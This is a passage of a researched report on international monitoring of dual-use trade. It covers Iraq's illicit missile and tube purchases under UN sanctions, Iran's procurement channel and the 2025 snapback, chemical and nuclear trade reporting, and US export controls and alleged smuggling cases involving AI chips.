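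The Survey Group stressed that it had no mandate to judge foreign companies or governments, and that many of the Iraqi documents did not confirm that a deal went through. Its Iraqi witnesses also disagreed. Notes on captured tables of Syrian and Turkish contracts indicated that the Ministry of Trade had fronted for the Commission and the Ministry of Defence. The former trade minister denied buying anything for the Commission's factories. He at first claimed that his ministry had supplied the military only with civilian goods, but later admitted importing ammunition.

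Captured documents listed about 500 official and unofficial crossing points on Iraq's borders, but almost all goods entered through five major border crossings and the port of Umm Qasr. The UN's contractors at several of these places could check only oil-for-food goods, so a truck carrying missile engines could pass through without being checked by them.

### Engines, guidance equipment and laboratory instruments

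The largest known purchase was of engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Iraq wanted them for the Al Samoud 2, a ballistic missile it was developing. UNMOVIC counted at least 380 imported engines. A state trading company under the Military Industrialization Commission bought them through a local and a foreign trading company.

The Survey Group traced about 280 engines to Poland, though former officials gave figures of 200 and 250. UNMOVIC's higher figure may include other suppliers. As in Gharbiya's purchase in Russia, the parts came from missiles that a foreign military had retired. Middlemen collected the parts from scrap yards belonging to the Polish military's property agency, and many of the engines arrived damaged. Between January 2001 and August 2002, Iraq signed four contracts with a front company in Poland. One was for 96 engines for about $1.3 million, or some $13,000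 each.

Iraq was allowed to build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, but the arms embargo forbade it to import the engines. In February 2003 UNMOVIC determined that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit and was therefore prohibited. UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq had used some of its illicit imports to produce the missile, but did not specify which imports went into the finished missiles. Its statement therefore does not contradict the Survey Group, which found no evidence that Iraq ever fitted the Polish engines to operational missiles.

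UNMOVIC did not say exactly how it learned of the engines. It named its sources for the period as a group: Iraq's half-yearly declarations, purchasing information from inspections, interviews, and data that its specialists recovered from computers. On 27 January 2003, within two months of UNMOVIC's return to Iraq, its executive chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had imported 380 of the engines. He added that Iraq had also declared recent imports of guidance systems, test instruments and propellant chemicals, which suggests that Iraq had declared the engines too.

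The same state trading company also ordered missile guidance equipment through a contract with two foreign private companies and several subcontractors. The order included complete navigation systems with modern gyroscopes, accelerometers, satellite-positioning equipment, and machines for making and testing such parts. Iraq had depended on Gharbiya's second-hand instruments in 1995, but six or seven years later it was trying to buy the means to produce its own.

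How much of this equipment arrived is uncertain. A former official told the Survey Group that in 2001 the intelligence service obtained between 10 and 20 gyroscopes and 20 accelerometers from a Chinese firm. Iraq also signed contracts worth $10 million with North Korean companies, but North Korea backed away from some of the missile deals, and only 15 per cent of one contract was reportedly completed.

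The chemical and biological purchases were less alarming. Between 1999 and 2002, without UN authorisation, Iraq acquired corrosion-resistant chemical equipment and biological research instruments, including machines for reading DNA. It declared most of these items in October 2002, and UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had used the equipment for permitted purposes. The 1996 rules' presumption that an unreported import was meant for weapons would have been wrong here.

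The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists further deals, involving sterilisers, freeze dryers, a machine for making DNA and a production line for magnets. Many of the entries are only price quotations or unsuccessful orders. The magnet factory never received any equipment under its contract with a Romanian company. The Survey Group said it could not tell whether any of the listed deals had breached sanctions, because it did not know whether the UN had approved them and lacked full technical specifications.

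The Iraq Survey Group (2004) wrongly included a section on a Danish company in its report, and removed it from the 2005 printing because the transfer had taken place before the sanctions existed. The joint unit's records could have helped with such questions of timing, since they contained suppliers' notifications and their dates.

### An order that UNSCOM had already noticed

In 1998, Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission was planning to buy ammonium perchlorate, aluminium powder, carbon fibre and resin for the Al Fat'h, a solid-fuel missile. UNSCOM found out, and Butler told Iraq to submit a notification form. Iraq did so, stating that it would use 20 tons of ammonium perchlorate and 3 tons of aluminium powder to make propellant.

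The form would have let inspectors follow the chemicals from the border to the motor, and compare the amount used with the number of motors produced. But UN restrictions prevented the Iraqi trading company handling the order from shipping the goods through Jordan. In a letter marked top secret, the company proposed that the Commission publicly "cancel" the contract while it sent the goods by another route with false descriptions on the shipping papers. The company asked for 20 per cent more money to do this. It also suggested keeping all correspondence at the Commission's offices rather than at the missile project's site.

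The documents do not show whether the Commission agreed, but they are still the clearest evidence that Iraq took the mechanism seriously enough to plan around it. There would have been little reason to keep the letters away from the missile site unless someone was likely to search it. The proposal would also have left the joint unit with a convincing but false record of a notified sale that had fallen through, which an inspector could have disproved only by finding the powder.

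### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes abroad. Foreign intelligence services learned of the order, and one shipment was stopped in Jordan. In 2002 the American government argued publicly that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Most American intelligence agencies favoured the centrifuge explanation, but specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use.

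Nobody disputed that Iraq had secretly tried to buy the tubes, and the IAEA considered the attempt a breach of resolution 687 whatever the tubes were for. The open question was whether Iraq wanted them for rockets or centrifuges. The evidence from the interception was weaker on this than it seemed, because Iraq could not lawfully import such tubes for either purpose and so had to conceal the order in both cases. If it would have hidden nine out of ten such purchases for rockets and nine out of ten for centrifuges, discovering that it had hidden this one would not change the odds between the two.

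It was unclear from the tubes themselves whether they were meant for rockets or centrifuges. The strong alloy could be used in both. The specifications were unusually strict for a cheap rocket, which seemed to favour centrifuges, but the 81-millimetre diameter matched a rocket that Iraq was already making.

The IAEA could test Iraq's explanation once its inspectors returned. Iraq gave them design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples, and the inspectors questioned the engineers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that an extensive investigation had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. The records also showed why the specifications were so strict, as Iraqi engineers had changed them while working on the rocket. ElBaradei added that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed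 the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges.

The Survey Group reached the same conclusion about the tubes in 2004, with access to officials who no longer had to fear Saddam. It also found that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and found no evidence of an attempt to restart it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*.

Iraq's purchase of growth media had raised a similar suspicion, which proved correct. In both cases, Iraq claimed a use that was innocent or at least not prohibited, and inspectors checked the claim against records and physical evidence. The hospital explanation failed because the quantity and packaging of the media did not fit hospital use. The rocket explanation held up because Iraq had a real rocket of the right size, documented by years of paperwork. Knowing that Iraq had bought something secretly,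 and even exactly what it was, would not have been enough to tell the correct suspicion from the mistaken one.

### How the purchases came to light

The main cases reached investigators by different routes, and in several of them the first discovery left out much that became known later.

| Purchase | What first exposed it | What later evidence added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 380 SA-2 engines | Probably Iraq's declarations; UNMOVIC knew by January 2003 | Post-war documents and interviews on the Polish suppliers, prices and routes | The Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC found to be prohibited |
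| Guidance and test equipment | Iraq's declarations, at least in part | UNMOVIC's inspections, interviews and recovered computer data; post-war documents | Making and testing missile guidance systems |
| Chemical equipment and biological research instruments | For most items, Iraq's declarations of October 2002 | UNMOVIC's review of how Iraq had used them | Permitted uses |
| Propellant ingredients, 1998 | UNSCOM's discovery, by means not stated; Iraq notified only afterwards | Post-war documents on the plan for a false cancellation | The Al Fat'h missile |
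| Aluminium tubes, 2001 | Foreign intelligence, followed by the interception of a shipment | IAEA inspections and Iraqi records in 2003; the Survey Group's findings in 2004 | Artillery rockets |

None of these cases is known to have begun with a supplier's notification. UNMOVIC did not list such notifications among its sources on Iraq's illicit buying, even though governments were still sending them.

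Iraq's declarations revealed more than the drafters of the mechanism might have predicted, but Iraq made them only from October 2002 on, when the United States was threatening war and Iraq expected inspectors within weeks. Engines are hard to hide from inspectors who can enter the missile plant, so Iraq gained little by leaving them out. The declarations can't show what Iraq would have reported if it had expected no inspectors.

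The post-war documents are the richest source, but they have weaknesses. Charles Duelfer, who directed the Survey Group's investigation, warned that some Iraqi witnesses had reasons to reveal as little as possible, and that those facing trial might change their statements. The Ministry of Trade's records on the Jordanian protocol burned with its building in the first hours of the invasion. A government still in power does not open its purchasing files to foreign investigators, so people designing a monitoring system cannot count on such evidence.

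### Was the mechanism only "diminished"?

UNMOVIC called the mechanism an example of efficient trade regulation but conceded that its effectiveness "was diminished" when there were no inspections. The Survey Group reported that Iraq's illicit purchasing grew steadily in scale, variety and efficiency during those years.

The word "diminished" is accurate for the declared imports. Suppliers kept sending reports, so the joint unit had a partial record of what had entered Iraq, which inspectors could use when they returned. UNMOVIC later found no evidence that Iraq had used its dual-use chemical and biological purchases for weapons, but nobody could have known that in 2000. For almost four years, the mechanism could not fulfill its main purpose of providing assurance about end use.

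With or without inspectors, the forms could never have revealed a purchase that both sides concealed. After 1998, Iraq escaped the inspections that were supposed to catch such purchases. It therefore makes less sense to say that the mechanism became less effective against the engines and the guidance equipment, and saying so understates the loss of inspections.

In *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the Survey Group blamed the lack of effective monitoring for emboldening Saddam. This is plausible, but the chapter's dates make the effect hard to isolate. It traces the effort to rebuild the armed forces to 1997, more than a year before the inspectors left, and puts its peak in 2001, just after the Syrian and Turkish protocols had begun to bring in large sums. More money would probably have led to more purchases even if inspectors had stayed. Blix told the Council that some illicit missile-related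 imports had arrived as late as December 2002, after UNMOVIC had returned to Iraq.

The speed of events after the inspectors returned is better evidence of how much their absence had mattered. UNMOVIC resumed work at the end of November 2002, reported the engines to the Council in January 2003 and ruled the Al Samoud 2 missile illegal in February. In March Iraq was destroying the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. Iraq had signed its first known contract for the Polish engines in January 2001, so the purchases had gone on for nearly two years with no inspector in the country to find them. The threat of war by then surely made Iraq more cooperative than it had been with UNSCOM, but inspectors still had to visit the plants and test sites to establish that the missile exceeded the range limit.

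Even after the inspectors left, Iraq's suppliers also met resistance outside the country. In 2000 an Indian company complained to Al-Basha'ir that most of the goods the Military Industrialization Commission had ordered from it had been seized on the way, although the papers did not name Iraq as the destination. The Indian government began investigating the company in 2001, but the company kept selling to Iraq while it considered changing its name.

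## The end of the mechanism and later systems for reporting sensitive trade, 2003 to 2026

UN inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, shortly before the invasion. In May the Security Council adopted resolution 1483, which lifted every UN prohibition on trade with Iraq except the arms embargo. The Council also closed the 661 Committee and began winding up the oil-for-food programme, and the Goods Review List lapsed with them.

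Iraq could now buy dual-use goods without anyone's permission, a situation the mechanism's drafters had prepared for. The duty to report the purchases was the only remaining UN check on them.

### A duty that nobody performed

UNMOVIC held that the mechanism stayed in force until the Council decided otherwise, because resolution 1483 had reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations. The IAEA (2004) agreed, but told the Council in October 2004 that no state, including Iraq, had sent it a notification since the inspectors left. A year later, the IAEA (2005) reminded governments of their duty to notify and said it had received no notifications in the previous six months.

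The inspectors' absence can't fully explain this, because supplier governments had kept reporting from 1999 to 2002 with no inspectors in Iraq. But in those years an exporter needed UN approval to sell to Iraq, so its government was already handling the contract. After May 2003, a company could ship a listed pump without telling any official that the buyer was Iraqi. The Iraqi government, which had filled out the other form, had collapsed.

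The reporting duty also covered goods leaving Iraq, which had by then become the more urgent problem. Looters were stripping sites that inspectors had once monitored. UNMOVIC (2005) was studying 109 sites that had held about 7,900 listed items (4,780 chemical, 3,000 missile-related and 130 biological). It could not determine where all the removed equipment had gone. Countries were supposed to report any such equipment they imported from Iraq, but scrap dealers were unlikely to disclose its origin.

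On 29 June 2007 the Council adopted resolution 1762, which immediately ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq team. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was free of prohibited weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* (2007). In his last briefing, UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, warned about small purchases of toxic chemicals by armed groups. He told the UN Security Council (2007) that insurgents had reportedly combined explosives with chlorine, a chemical the UN had monitored.

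The Council again reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations in resolution 1762, without listing them. A British official told Arms Control Today that the old restrictions still applied. If those included the duty to notify, governments still had to report every listed fermenter their suppliers sent to Iraq, but the joint unit meant to receive those reports had lost its staff.

### What resolution 1957 ended

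The Council removed most of the remaining measures on 15 December 2010. Resolution 1957 terminated the "weapons of mass destruction, missile, and civil nuclear-related measures" imposed in named paragraphs of resolution 687 and one paragraph of resolution 707, "and as reaffirmed in subsequent relevant resolutions". That provision does not name resolution 715, which approved the monitoring plans, or resolution 1051. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Takes Action to End Iraq Sanctions, Terminate Oil-For-Food Programme* (2010).

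The better reading is that the duty to notify ended in 2010 at the latest. One of the terminated paragraphs, paragraph 10 of resolution 687, contained both Iraq's pledge never to acquire the weapons again and the request for a plan to monitor that pledge. The notifications existed only to help check the pledge, so they had no purpose once it was no longer a Council measure. A strict reader could still argue that the Council never repealed the duty, because resolution 1051 bound all states in its own right and the Council could easily have named it but did not.

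On that reading, the mechanism was law for more than fourteen years. Supplier governments had to report throughout, except in the first few months, but inspectors were in Iraq to check the goods for only about two and a half years.

The Council justified its decision partly by citing the treaties and codes Iraq had joined. Iraq became a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention in February 2009. A year later it provisionally accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors more information and wider access. In August 2010 it subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, under which states exchange information about their missile policies and launches.

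These commitments replaced the mechanism's four lists unevenly. The Convention and the Protocol both provide for trade reports and inspections. The Hague Code does not require inspections or provide any check on missile imports. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) pointed out that the treaty banning biological weapons has no verification system. A fermenter bound for Iraq, the standard case in 1996, no longer had to be reported internationally.

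### Permission to sell to Iran

Five years later the Council set up another system to monitor one country's dual-use imports, this time requiring permission for sales. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as coordinator. The Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231, including a "procurement channel" through which states could apply to sell Iran nuclear and dual-use goods. The channel opened in January 2016.

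The channel covered two lists of goods that exporting states already used for nuclear trade, one of specifically nuclear items and one of dual-use items. It also covered related services, such as training, finance and brokering. A state had to apply even if the goods had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so a precision machine tool for a car-parts factory could need the Security Council's approval.

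The maker of the machine tool had to apply through its own government, which sent the proposal to the Council. According to *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, the proposal had to describe the goods, give the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, and state the intended use and its location. Iran's industry ministry signed a certificate confirming that use. If the goods were for the nuclear programme, Iran's atomic energy organisation signed instead, and the IAEA received a copy of the proposal.

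The Council passed the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, whose members represented the parties to the agreement, including Iran. The group had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension, and it could recommend approval only by consensus. If it recommended refusal, two members together had five working days to refer the case to the Joint Commission, the agreement's governing body, which had another ten to decide. The Council then had five working days to act on the recommendation.

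An ordinary proposal should therefore have taken five to seven weeks. Vanessa Frazier, the diplomat who oversaw the resolution for the Council in 2024, reported an actual average of 50 calendar days in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024). That was much slower than the Goods Review List in 2002, when officials needed about eight working days for a complete contract. But an exporter to Iran knew when to expect an answer, whereas a hold in the 661 Committee could last indefinitely.

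The channel was weaker than the Iraqi mechanism in one respect, because its reviewers had no second, separate report to compare. The supplier's government collected the Iranian certificate and submitted it with its own information, so any contradiction between the two was likely to disappear before the reviewers saw the file.

On-site checks also depended largely on the supplier's government. Under the agreement, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used specifically nuclear imports. For dual-use goods, the supplier's government had to confirm that it had obtained the right to verify their use and location and was able to exercise it. The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission let the government decide whether to explain how it planned to do this. An embassy with two commercial officers might have had the right to inspect a machine tool but lacked the expertise to judge what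 the factory was making with it.

### How much trade used the channel

States made little use of it at first. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear programmes, counted 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, and two of those submitted that year were only for displaying equipment at an exhibition. Use then increased, and King's College London reported eight proposals in one six-month reporting period and 13 in the next, for a total of 37. That total runs to about mid-2018.

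The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and stopped attending the working group. States made only 15 more proposals in the next six and a half years. By December 2024 the total was 52, from five countries. The Council had approved 37 and refused five, and the applicants had withdrawn ten.

The reviewers do not seem to have become stricter. When the total stood at 37 proposals, 34 had a result, and the Council had approved 24 of those, or 71 per cent. It approved 13 of the 18 settled later, or 72 per cent. Applications fell, probably because of American sanctions. A European company with the Council's permission to sell a machine tool to Iran could still lose its American customers or its bank.

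By the end, the channel was receiving no proposals. Frazier recorded no new ones in the second half of 2024, and the Joint Commission (2025) had none under review between December and the following May. The working group still met five times in those months, bringing its total to 99 meetings for 52 proposals.

A few transfers needed only a notification, including those of equipment for light water reactors, the common type of nuclear power station. States sent four of these notifications in the same half-year that nobody applied for permission, so the only part of the system still in use was the part that resembled the Iraqi mechanism.

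Some buyers went around the channel. King's College London, summarising the UN report that counted 13 new proposals, noted six cases of illicit procurement that would have needed the Council's approval in advance. The two figures can't give a rate of evasion, because the six are only the cases that somebody discovered and reported. When the agreement took effect, the Council had also disbanded a panel of experts that investigated breaches of the earlier sanctions on Iran and could have helped find more cases.

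Nuclear inspections shrank in these years too. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and later had the IAEA's monitoring equipment for the agreement removed. Frazier reported that by August 2024 the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and some of their main parts. The procurement channel stayed open throughout, but nobody could tell from its files whether a machine tool approved in 2017 was by then making centrifuge rotors.

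### The return of sanctions in 2025

Resolution 2231 contained an unusual rule known as snapback. If a party to the agreement complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return.

In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes in favour but received four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions, the United Nations reported. Six earlier resolutions applied again from 27 September, New York time, as they had before July 2015, according to a note from the UN spokesperson's office quoted in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025).

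The restored rules ban most of the sales that the procurement channel could approve. They restrict trade in items with nuclear or missile uses and let states seize banned goods (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). There are narrow exceptions. Under the same sanctions more than a decade earlier, the sanctions committee received three notifications in one reporting period about deliveries to the Bushehr nuclear power station (UN Security Council, 2012).

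Russia's delegate told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to RFE/RL (2025), and called attempts to revive the old resolutions null and void. The procurement channel would have closed even without a snapback, because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom date the closure to September, three weeks earlier than Russia does.

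Members of the Security Council still disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran exist. A Russian exporter may therefore consider a sale of dual-use equipment legal when a French customs officer considers it smuggling. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a Washington research institute that favours strong sanctions, told RFE/RL that he would judge success by whether the Western governments could recreate the panel of experts. A panel would need the cooperation of the divided Council.

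### Chemical and nuclear trade reports

The Iraqi and Iranian systems each applied to one country and depended on the Council's continued agreement. UNMOVIC concluded from its experience that there should be a broader system that combined national export controls, universal notification of exports and imports, and on-site inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol each provide part of this for the states that have joined them.

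The Convention has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. The treaty divides chemicals into three schedules, the first of which contains substances with few uses apart from weapons, such as sarin. When one member sends any Schedule 1 chemical to another, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. Tiny medical quantities of one toxin, saxitoxin, are exempt from the waiting period. The notification rule is the closest surviving equivalent of the procedure in resolution 1051, since two governments separately report the same shipment before it leaves.

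Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with larger civilian markets. Governments report trade in these chemicals only once a year, within 90 days of the year's end. Each declares how much of a chemical it imported and exported, by country, and the OPCW compares the figures. Suppose one government declares exports of 400 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics and cement, and its neighbour declares imports of 340. The missing 60 tonnes might be a December shipment that arrived in January, a cargo the buyer resold on the way, or a diversion.

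Yearly totals can match even when both sides' reports contain errors, because a shipment that one side forgot can cancel out one that the other side forgot. The Iraqi mechanism handled this better because it matched reports sale by sale. Governments have also counted imports and exports differently. To reduce false discrepancies, the members adopted guidelines in 2008 that defined both as physical movements across a border, excluding transit.

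OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants above certain sizes. A firm that only buys and resells chemicals has no such plant, so routine inspections do not cover the kind of trader that Iraq called the local market. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997, relies mainly on exporting governments to report trade. A government that has accepted the protocol reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials every quarter, with the quantity, the date and the intended location of use. The report is due within 60 days of the quarter's end, so the goods have often arrived before the IAEA learns of them. The importing government has to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks. Inspectors can request access to the place where the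 equipment went, normally with 24 hours' notice.

The Protocol's list is much narrower than the nuclear list that Iraq's suppliers used. It covers goods designed or prepared for nuclear work, such as reactor vessels and centrifuge components, and a few materials like heavy water. It does not include dual-use machine tools, and it would ordinarily exclude plain high-strength aluminium tubes like the ones Iraq ordered in 2001, which became the most disputed nuclear import of the period.

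| System | Who reports, and when | Is permission needed? | Are two reports compared? | Inspection behind the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq mechanism, 1996 to 2010 | Iraq and the supplier's government, before shipment | Not for ordinary dual-use items, but sanctions separately required approval until 2003 | Yes, sale by sale | UN and IAEA inspectors anywhere in Iraq, while they were in the country |
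| Iran procurement channel, 2016 to 2025 | The supplier's government, before shipment, with an Iranian certificate | Yes, from the Security Council; a few nuclear transfers needed only a notification | No, there was one application | The supplier's government for dual-use goods, the IAEA for specifically nuclear goods |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Both governments, at least 30 days before the transfer | Not from the OPCW, but only members may trade, and only for permitted purposes | Yes, transfer by transfer | Routine visits to declared facilities; challenge inspections on request |
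| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedules 2 and 3 | Both governments, once a year, after the trade | Not from the OPCW | Yes, as yearly totals for each pair of countries | Routine visits to declared plants above certain sizes; challenge inspections on request |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | The exporter's government, every quarter, after the export | Not from the IAEA | Only if the IAEA asks the importer to confirm | IAEA access to the place of use, normally with 24 hours' notice |

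## AI chip exports, smuggling and existing reporting rules, 2022 to 2026

No treaty requires governments to report their trade in AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models. Reports exist only where national rules require them, and most of those rules are American. These rules apply well beyond American territory because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with its technology.

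### From the designer to the data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia, the largest supplier, and its competitor AMD design chips but own no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them. Either TSMC or a specialised packaging firm then joins each processor to its memory. Server makers such as Super Micro Computer build the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies, data-centre operators and resellers.

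Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it ships. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a rough figure in October 2025, saying the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year. He was counting two processors per package, so customers had received about three million packages. They had placed far fewer orders, since one order can cover hundreds of chips.

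The early part of this chain is easy to follow because a few large companies make and package nearly all the chips and know how many they produced. It gets harder after that because a server maker knows its own customer but may never learn that the customer resold the machines or that a freight company redirected them, as happened in Iraq's chains of brokers.

By the mid-2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, which was easier and seemed to be legal. A rented chip stays at its declared address, so an inspector can find it there without knowing who is using it.

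### How US rules define a controlled chip

The main measure in the US rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations. The speed is the theoretical maximum. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

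Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled. Below that, control also depends on performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip is controlled if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

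Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which fell just under the limits on both TPP and density. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

Like the volume limits for Iraq's chemical reactor vessels, these thresholds let an official classify a product from its data sheet. But TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal for running large models, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, and a few months later the government agreed to grant licences.

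### Export rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection test with one for performance density. It also extended the controls to chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, a phrase that later caused a dispute.

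In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that depended on a country's tier, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. It was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

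Another January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), applies to companies that make or package certain advanced chips. They must presume that the chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise, for example because the US government has approved the designer.

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for Nvidia's H200 or similar chips. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Blackwell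 chips have a TPP of about 36,000, well over the limit.

To qualify, the exporter must report how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, and its sales to China and Macau can't exceed half that number. It must also show that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory tests a sample before each shipment leaves the country. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that President Trump also announced that the United States would receive 25 per cent.

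Like UNSCOM's consumption test for growth media, the 50 per cent cap applies to the total and not just to individual sales. But UNSCOM's test depended on how much Iraq's hospitals could use, while the American cap depends on how much Americans have bought, so a Chinese buyer with no plausible use for its chips could still be within the cap.

The Commerce Department expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China by early December 2026. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

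On 19 November 2026 the department extended its controls to rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. By the formula, that is the capacity of 758 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings.

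According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Thailand starts serving a Chinese company above the limit two years after buying its chips, the data centre needs permission then. Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the operator refuses to provide enough, the government will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

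Lawyers question whether the department can regulate this service. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It now says that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, because the chips were "for an entity" in China. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about past arrangements contestable.

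The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and began requiring licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. Before then, an American company could generally ship an H100 server to Kuala Lumpur without a licence.

### Smuggling cases and how they came to light

Prosecutors say that smugglers exploited this difference between Malaysia and China. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges, not yet tested in court, that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He and his partners allegedly told American manufacturers that the servers' users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then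 had freight companies send the servers on to China.

One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list correctly showed the first leg of the shipment, from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's partners allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If the servers had been listed goods bound for Iraq in 1997, Malaysia would have had to notify the joint unit after receiving that email.

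The order works out at about $280,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

A larger case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting at least $2.5 billion in servers to China. At Lui's prices, that would be about 70,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

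*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. If so, an on-site inspection took place and failed. A server's casing shows little about its contents, so besides counting the machines, an inspector has to check that they contain working chips with the right serial numbers.

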